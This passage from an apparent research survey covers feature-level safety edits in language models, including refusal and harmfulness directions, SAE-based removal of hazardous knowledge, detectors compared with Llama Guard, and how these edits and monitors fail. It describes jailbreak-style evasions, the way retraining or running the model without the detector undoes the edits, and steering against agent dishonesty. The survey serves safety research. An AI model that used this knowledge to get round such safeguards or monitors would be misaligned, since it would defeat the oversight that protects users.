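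Refusal may not be a single category either. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for harmless requests the model wrongly refused overlapped with those for requests it answered. This appears to conflict with the grouping Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the input, so where the activations for these mistaken refusals fall may depend on the model or the task.

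Later work supports the separation of harmfulness and refusal, but their relationship varies between models. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge in certain layers across five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Across four models, refusal depended on harmfulness in two, on broader moral content in one, and not clearly on either in the fourth. One steering result also failed to reproduce when the researchers compared it with random directions of equal strength.

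A harmfulness direction can track something other than harmfulness. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the direction's readings in 71 of 75 training runs. An editor who builds such a direction should therefore use harmful and harmless examples with matching endings.

### A hazard feature that affected safety advice

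Editing a feature for dangerous content instead of one for refusal doesn't avoid the problem. Ronge and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B to see whether Anthropic's published demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet would generalize. The basic method worked, and some quite abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, activated and steered the model much as their labels suggested.

One layer-18 feature was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography. With the feature unchanged, the model continued a sentence about chemical experiments by recommending protective glasses. With the feature turned down, it gave general advice about pouring and mixing chemicals and did not mention protection. An editor who turned this feature down to reduce dangerous content might therefore remove safety advice. This result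 comes from a single prompt, so it is unclear how often this happens.

A successful test of an edit at one strength is weak evidence about another, because the effects changed with strength in ways that would be hard to predict. Applying a feature for the effects of coffee on health at strength 5 made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. At 6 it named tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at 2.

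Labels were also a poor guide to how neighbouring features differed. For each of five coffee features in the same layer, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label, such as café terms for a feature about café culture. The matching feature had the strongest response of the five for only two of the sets. If features for related risks behave like these coffee features, an editor can't choose between them by reading their labels.

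Ronge and colleagues selected their examples and used one model with one family of SAEs, so they can't estimate what share of features is unreliable. They conclude that safety work should rely less on what a feature seems to represent and more on testing how changing it affects the output.

### Features for specific risks

General-purpose SAEs may have few features for rare categories such as terrorism. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, therefore trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B on text about pornography, politics, violence and terror. They produced a database of 1,758 features with written explanations.

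To find these features, they used 10,000 pairs of texts. In each pair, a language model had rewritten the original to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible. For n pairs, a feature's score is

score = (pairs in which it fires on the original but not the rewrite) / n

The best SAE allowed 200 active features per token and had 406 features that scored above 0.25. An SAE that allowed 20 active features had 130 that scored above 0.25, and one that allowed 2,000 had three. The best SAE also covered pornography in finer detail, but the explanations of its features matched their activations only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.37 for the SAE that allowed 20.

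These features can distinguish text about a risky topic from very similar text without it. The pairs give less evidence that the features can distinguish neighbouring risks, because each pair only compares text that contains a concept with text that doesn't. A terrorism feature could pass this test and still fire on other kinds of violence.

The pairs also define risk by topic instead of by harm. The examples include a description of a shooting game for terror and a news report about an attack for violence. Suppressing features found this way could make the model worse at discussing the news without making it less likely to help with an attack.

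The filter for including a feature was also lenient, requiring a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2. Half the texts contained the concept, so a feature's precision could be much lower on ordinary text, where the concept is rare.

Weng and colleagues also checked three features against the addresses of 20 pornographic websites. One feature, in layer 26, seemed to respond to what the sites were, while two in layer 17 responded to patterns in the addresses. All three barely activated on OnlyFans, even though the model confidently classified it as an adult site. The model must have relied on something else, which an edit to these three features would probably have missed. In another test, features for exploitation activated weakly or not at all on a harmful request in Hindi, and the model did not give a safe reply.

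The rate of unsafe replies was 22% with a pornography feature set to zero and 74% with it strengthened, so the feature influences behaviour. But strengthening it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 49.8% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A safety team would be more likely to want the feature set to zero, but the comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it can't show whether that edit helped.

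### Removing dangerous knowledge

Researchers have tested feature edits most directly by trying to remove hazardous knowledge. As a proxy for that knowledge, they usually use scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early removal method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) also lowered accuracy on introductory virology and computer security, which are harmless subjects related to the hazardous ones.

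In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models by editing SAE features. They chose features that fired often on hazardous biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to a negative value whenever they fired. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For Gemma 2B, that left 172 of 1,273 biology questions.

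In a case study, setting one feature to zero left the probability of the right answer above 0.99. Setting it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with equal confidence. This second edit redirected the model to another answer rather than removing its knowledge, since a model that had lost the knowledge would presumably have been less confident.

That feature responds to evolution, natural selection and adaptation, which are ordinary parts of biology. The researchers measured side effects with questions on US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they could detect damage to those subjects but not to harmless knowledge of evolution.

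With 10 to 20 features, the method removed a significant share of the targeted answers in Gemma 2 2B. It reduced performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU, a method that changes the model's weights, but did less damage to the prediction of ordinary text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve greatly. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) later reported a variant that retained more safe knowledge than either the earlier method or RMU.

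In another experiment, they kept the original features as triggers but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. Removal became much weaker in Gemma 2 2B but worked as well as before in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the chosen features may have mainly detected the topic, after which almost any large push spoiled the answer.

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use SAE features only for detection. They train a simple classifier on how often and how strongly the features fire as the model writes. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, the system replies "I don't know"; otherwise the model continues unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also keeps the weights fixed but redirects the activations. The table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity questions and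 on MMLU.

| Method and model | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE detector, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.8% | 0% | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| SAE detector, Gemma 3 1B | 32.2% | 0% | 35.9% | 34.5% |
| Redirection, Zephyr 7B | 43.1% | 26.5% | 58.9% | 58.1% |

The scores of zero are weaker evidence of suppressed knowledge than they seem. Guessing would score 25%, so a zero means that the detector fired and the system declined to answer. The two small models had also started only seven or eight points above chance, so they had little knowledge to suppress. Zephyr's result is better evidence that a method of this kind can suppress knowledge a model has, because its score fell from 18 points above chance to close to chance.

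For a detector of this type, mismatches translate directly into failures. If a reply of "I don't know" reveals nothing, then

average leakage ≤ miss rate × largest possible leakage

average damage ≤ false alarm rate × largest possible damage

These limits apply only to the mix of requests on which the editor measured the error rates. A new kind of request can have a much higher miss rate.

Li and colleagues traced some false alarms to a feature that fires on confident openings such as "The correct answer is". These openings were common in the examples of text to suppress, so the classifier had partly learned a style of answering. Readable features made this error easier to find.

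Repeated sampling, reworded prompts and further fine-tuning raised accuracy on the suppressed questions to no more than 0.25%. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the detector. The method therefore suits a model that users can use only through a company's servers.

Changing the weights has not reliably solved that problem either. None of the well-known methods tested in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) withstood retraining on the removed subject. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), brief retraining raised Zephyr 7B's accuracy on hazardous biology from 26% to 51% after researchers had applied one common method. In a second test, accuracy reached 63% without a newer defence and 36% with it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods also fail when developers compress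 a model's weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make it cheaper to run.

### The case for imperfect edits

An edit that captures only part of the category can still be worth having when it stops 80% of harmful replies, especially if most users aren't trying to get around it. For instance, weakening one persona feature reduced misalignment in several fine-tuned models, even though the feature did not cover every kind of misbehaviour.

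An edit can also be one of several safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each miss 20% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 20% still do. Combining safeguards therefore helps most when they work in different ways.

Zhao and colleagues compared two safeguards that miss different kinds of harmful requests. One used the harmfulness representation as a detector, and the other was Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe requests. They tested both on harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. The detector caught 75% of the requests that used persuasion, compared with 18% for Llama Guard. On requests placed inside elaborate templates, the detector caught 54% and Llama Guard 91%. Using both would cover each one's weaker area, but it would also combine their false alarms.

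Supporters can also argue that editors don't need to understand a feature fully if its effects are reliable. Ronge and colleagues compare this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on evidence of their benefits and side effects, without fully understanding how the drugs work.

### The case against relying on them

Drug trials test a treatment on many varied patients, but many of the feature edits described here have been tested on only a few prompts, one model or one set of multiple-choice questions. Unlike a disease, a determined user can also keep trying until they find a case that the safeguard misses, so an average success rate of 80% offers little protection against them.

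An SAE feature, a monitor that reads it and a classifier trained on examples selected with it may all miss the same cases, so together they may protect less than three independent safeguards would. A feature that passed every test may also have no close match when developers retrain the SAE for an updated model, because learned features can differ between training runs.

The strength of these objections depends on what the editor claims. Current evidence can support the claim that an edit reduces a tested behaviour, but not that the model has lost a dangerous ability or can no longer deceive, because the ability may rely on parts of the model that the edit didn't change.

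### Evidence to have before deployment

The most important evidence about a safety edit is the model's behaviour on cases that people selected and labelled without using the edited feature. These should include each subtype, language and style of request that the edit must cover, and attempts by skilled testers to find failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so an editor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Those tests must be drawn from the kinds of request the model will receive.

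Tests for damage should focus on harmless cases close to the category. An edit to hazardous biology, for example, should be tested on introductory virology and evolution, because a large loss in either might barely change a general MMLU average. Selectivity scores can help if they include these nearby cases.

Editors should count invalid replies separately from good ones. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), a detector triggered steering against dishonesty. The share of honest outcomes peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further but more outcomes were invalid, so an editor who measured only dishonesty would have chosen the worse setting.

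The tests should use the model exactly as people will run it, including any compression, system prompt and other safeguards. If developers plan to release the weights, the tests must also cover attempts to retrain the model or remove the edit. The editor should also compare the edit with simpler options, such as an instruction in the system prompt or a separate classifier, because a feature edit that does no better adds risk for little benefit.

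After deployment, the editor still needs a way to find failures without relying on the feature. Subject to privacy rules, the editor can use user reports and random samples of conversations. In the earlier example, about one reply in 500 would contain a failure that survived the edit, so people would have to read roughly 1,500 random replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

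## Building features to fit human categories

An editor who can't find a learned feature that matches a category can train one on labeled examples. A person or another model has to label those examples, and any mistakes in the labels carry over into the feature.

### Directions from labelled examples

Two familiar ways to turn labels into a direction are to subtract the average activation of non-members from that of members, and to train a linear probe. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with SAE features and introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it.

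They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features and used 144 training examples for each. The table gives averages over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. AUC measures detection. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, like the one Wang, Hu and colleagues used.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
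| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Steering with the difference between averages worked somewhat better than steering with the SAE features, and ReFT-r1 worked much better. But labels alone did not make a method good at steering, since the probe had the same labels and came last. Using labels to pick a better SAE feature improved only detection. ReFT-r1 probably did well because its training included the steering task.

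Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the SAE labels were poor. Poor labels hurt the SAE more than the other methods, because a mislabelled feature is used to steer towards a concept it doesn't represent, while the other methods learn from examples of the concept named in the label.

### The reply of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that SAEs can steer well if researchers choose and label the features differently. The features they matched to Stack Exchange tags came close to AxBench's LoRA score in Gemma 2 9B.

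They scored each pair of feature and tag with a version of F1 calculated as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. If a feature fires on a share r of the tagged posts and a share f of the others, the score is

F1 = 2r / (2r + 999f + 1 − r)

A feature that fires on 90% of baseball posts and 1% of other posts scores 0.15, while one that fires on 40% of baseball posts and 0.02% of other posts scores 0.50. The method therefore favours features with few false alarms, even if they miss much of the category.

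AxBench chose its concepts first and used whichever feature had the matching label, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all pairs of features and tags from 11 forums and kept the 50 best pairs. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, while by their account AxBench used one strength for all features. They took the LoRA score from AxBench's concepts instead of running LoRA on the tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on random feature labels, so the tags were probably easier concepts, which would explain part of the SAEs' improvement.

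Comparing features with prompts on the same tags is fairer. The features brought the concept into the text nearly as well as prompting did, but their overall scores were lower. For instance, a "China" feature made the model answer a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction.

The carefully selected features steered better than random ones, even with their original automatic labels. But the method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

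The reply shows that a dictionary can contain features that steer well, but an editor's category may not be among the 50 best matches. The category may not have a feature at all. AxBench did not test that case either, because it took all its concepts from feature labels.

### Reserving units in a sparse autoencoder

AlignSAE, the method Yang and colleagues used to give each of six relations its own unit, guarantees that a unit exists. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 invented biographies and questions about them, then froze it. Next they trained an SAE with 10,000 ordinary units and six reserved ones, at first only to rebuild the activations. In a second stage, they added three terms to the loss:

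L = L(SAE) + λ₁L(label) + λ₂L(separation) + λ₃L(answer)

The label term trains the reserved unit for the question's relation to be the most active of the six. The separation term penalises correlation between reserved and ordinary units, to keep information about the relation out of the rest of the dictionary. The answer term trains the reserved units to help predict the answer. Each question therefore needs two labels, its relation and its correct answer.

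To test control, they asked GPT-2 about one relation while adding the direction for another. A swap succeeded if GPT-2 gave the right answer for the added relation, for example by naming a person's university when asked for their date of birth. They then repeated the training, leaving out one term at a time.

| Training | Correct unit most active, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
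| No label term | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No separation term | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No answer term | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Chance in the first column is 16.7%. Each row uses the steering strength that worked best for it, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. (The paper's abstract gives a higher success rate for swaps, 94.8%.)

Without the separation term, the units still identified most relations but could hardly change an answer. Without the answer term, they identified relations no better than chance, yet strong steering with them often worked. A supervised unit can therefore detect a category without controlling it, or the reverse.

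Even with all three terms, the units controlled the type of answer better than the specific fact. At the best strength, three-quarters of the failed swaps gave the right type of answer, such as a university, but not the correct one.

### Supervised dictionaries for image models

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) decide before training what every feature in the dictionary will represent. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of attributes such as hair colour, pose and location, so they knew which attributes each prompt contained. Each attribute has a block of ten numbers, which are the same in every prompt that mentions it and zero in the rest. Training learns these numbers, along with a decoder that turns them into the generator's internal representation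 of the prompt.

They then changed brown hair to blond in combinations absent from the training prompts. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them, although other parts of the image sometimes changed too. They note that hair colour may be an easy case. The edit also acts on the encoded prompt, where "brown" and "blond" began as different words, so the result is little evidence about the distinctions the generator makes later.

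In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) combine learned and supervised units. They started with an SAE of 65,536 units for the vision part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Only 19% of the units scored above average for both interpretability and steering. Although the SAE was trained on ImageNet images, it had no unit for 27–45% of the concepts in two lists based on ImageNet.

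They deleted the weakest units, kept 30,000, and added a unit for each missing concept on the user's list. They trained the new units to restore the reconstruction quality lost through deletion, match the concept labels, and keep each concept readable after decoding. The user supplies only the names of the concepts. A CLIP model then estimates how well each name fits each training image, so the new units learn CLIP's version of the category.

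| Units | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All original units | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Original units kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New supervised units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Final SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Across three image models, the paper reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steering. In LLaVA, nearly all of the gain came from deleting weak units, since the units kept from the original SAE scored about as well as the final SAE. The new units were easier to interpret but steered less well than the ones kept. For example, one unit trained for "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer". The new units' interpretability score may also be too high, because it relies on a larger CLIP model that could share errors with the CLIP model that supplied the labels.

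### Building categories into the model

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then uses them to reach its final answer. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, point out that a concept labelled "has stripes" may depend on the background or on something else that often appears with stripes. Their model makes such errors easier to find by linking every concept to example images, called prototypes.

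The model usually divides an image into parts, finds the prototype most similar to each part, and looks up that prototype's concepts in a table. It then predicts the final answer from those concepts. If only two prototypes in the table have the concept "red", then "red" means "looks like the first or the second prototype". Training requires a way to divide up the images, as well as concept labels, which can come from another model.

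On bird photographs, the model identified concepts with 90.0% accuracy and species with 63.4%, compared with 89.9% and 63.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On celebrity faces, it identified concepts with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary model.

The main benefit is that people can correct the table. After training on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong labels, the model identified concepts with about 93% accuracy. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised this to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it to 97.8%. But the table can't show everything that defines a concept. A neural network still matches each new image to a prototype, and the match could depend on the lighting, for example.

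*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. Its model, Steerling-8B, learned more than 33,000 concepts during its original training. An automatic system labelled over a trillion tokens for this training. The model's score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions, so an editor can see how much each concept adds. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

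Steerling-8B also has an unlabelled channel for information that the named concepts leave out. If that channel also contains information about a category, suppressing the named concept won't remove the category completely. Because the method requires training a model from scratch, it doesn't help someone who needs to edit an existing one.

### Does the model use the category?

The most serious objection to training a feature in an existing model is that the model may keep using its own distinctions. Suppose an image model has a feature for wings but none for birds. A unit trained on bird labels could classify almost every photograph correctly by relying on the wings feature. Strengthening the unit would add wings, and the editor might not notice until the model described a bat or an angel.

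Yang and colleagues accept that AlignSAE assigns one unit to each relation because it was trained to, and that this may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. In a harder task with 20 relations, a linear probe identified relations almost perfectly but was worse than AlignSAE at swapping them, so identifying a relation accurately does not guarantee being able to swap it well.

A successful swap is better evidence, but it shows only that the model responds to the added direction. To find out whether the model normally relies on that direction, an editor would have to remove it and check whether the model loses the distinction. If the distinction survives, the model has another way to represent it. None of the studies of supervised units bases its main result on this test.

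Another approach is to copy part of an activation from one input into another. Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, explains it in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his annotated rap lyrics about the dispute. Suppose a model correctly answers 2 × (3 + 5) and 3 × (2 + 1), and a researcher thinks that one part of the activation stores the sum in brackets. If that is right, copying that part from the second problem into the first should make the model answer 2 × 3 = 6. For a trained "bird" unit, the equivalent test would copy its value from a text about a penguin into one about a trout, then ask the model whether the animal has feathers.

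Potts warns that methods which learn where to intervene can find apparent structure even in networks with random weights. He considers generalisation to new cases the best safeguard, because structure found in random networks doesn't generalise meaningfully. But an editor who trains on every relevant case has none left for this test. For a category like birds, it would make sense to leave whole subtypes, such as penguins and owls, out of training and test the edit on them.

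Researchers have run parts of this test. Yang and colleagues showed that their units recognise new wording, but their main swap results don't separate new wording from old. El Harzli and colleagues edited new combinations of attributes, though each attribute had appeared in training. Yang and colleagues also checked whether steering made the text less fluent or predictable, but that check would not reveal changes to a neighbouring category.

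The evidence that a trained unit can control its category is therefore strongest for AlignSAE's six relations. GPT-2 had already learned to answer questions about each relation, a task that rewards telling them apart. An editor can't assume that a model's training also rewarded recognizing deception or harmfulness.

### Changing the category instead

If a model uses a different distinction from the human one, an editor can sometimes adopt it. An editor can use the Othello model's "my stone" and "your stone" without losing information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert them into black and white. Jørgensen and Hansen did something similar when they chose which tags to keep based on the features.

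A new category also needs a definition that people can apply without looking at the feature. If "bird" comes to mean whatever activates the bird feature, precision and recall will be perfect by definition, and the editor can't use them to judge how well the feature fits the category. The editor should test the new definition on new examples, since the old ones led to the change.

How far the editor can change the category depends on who set its boundary. Someone who wants fewer pictures of one species of gull may decide that a feature for several species is good enough. A moderator can't redefine hate speech to fit a feature if a policy already defines it, and a safety team can't leave out the cases that made the edit necessary. If a direction for lying covers only tall tales, the team can rename it but will still need another way to reduce deception.
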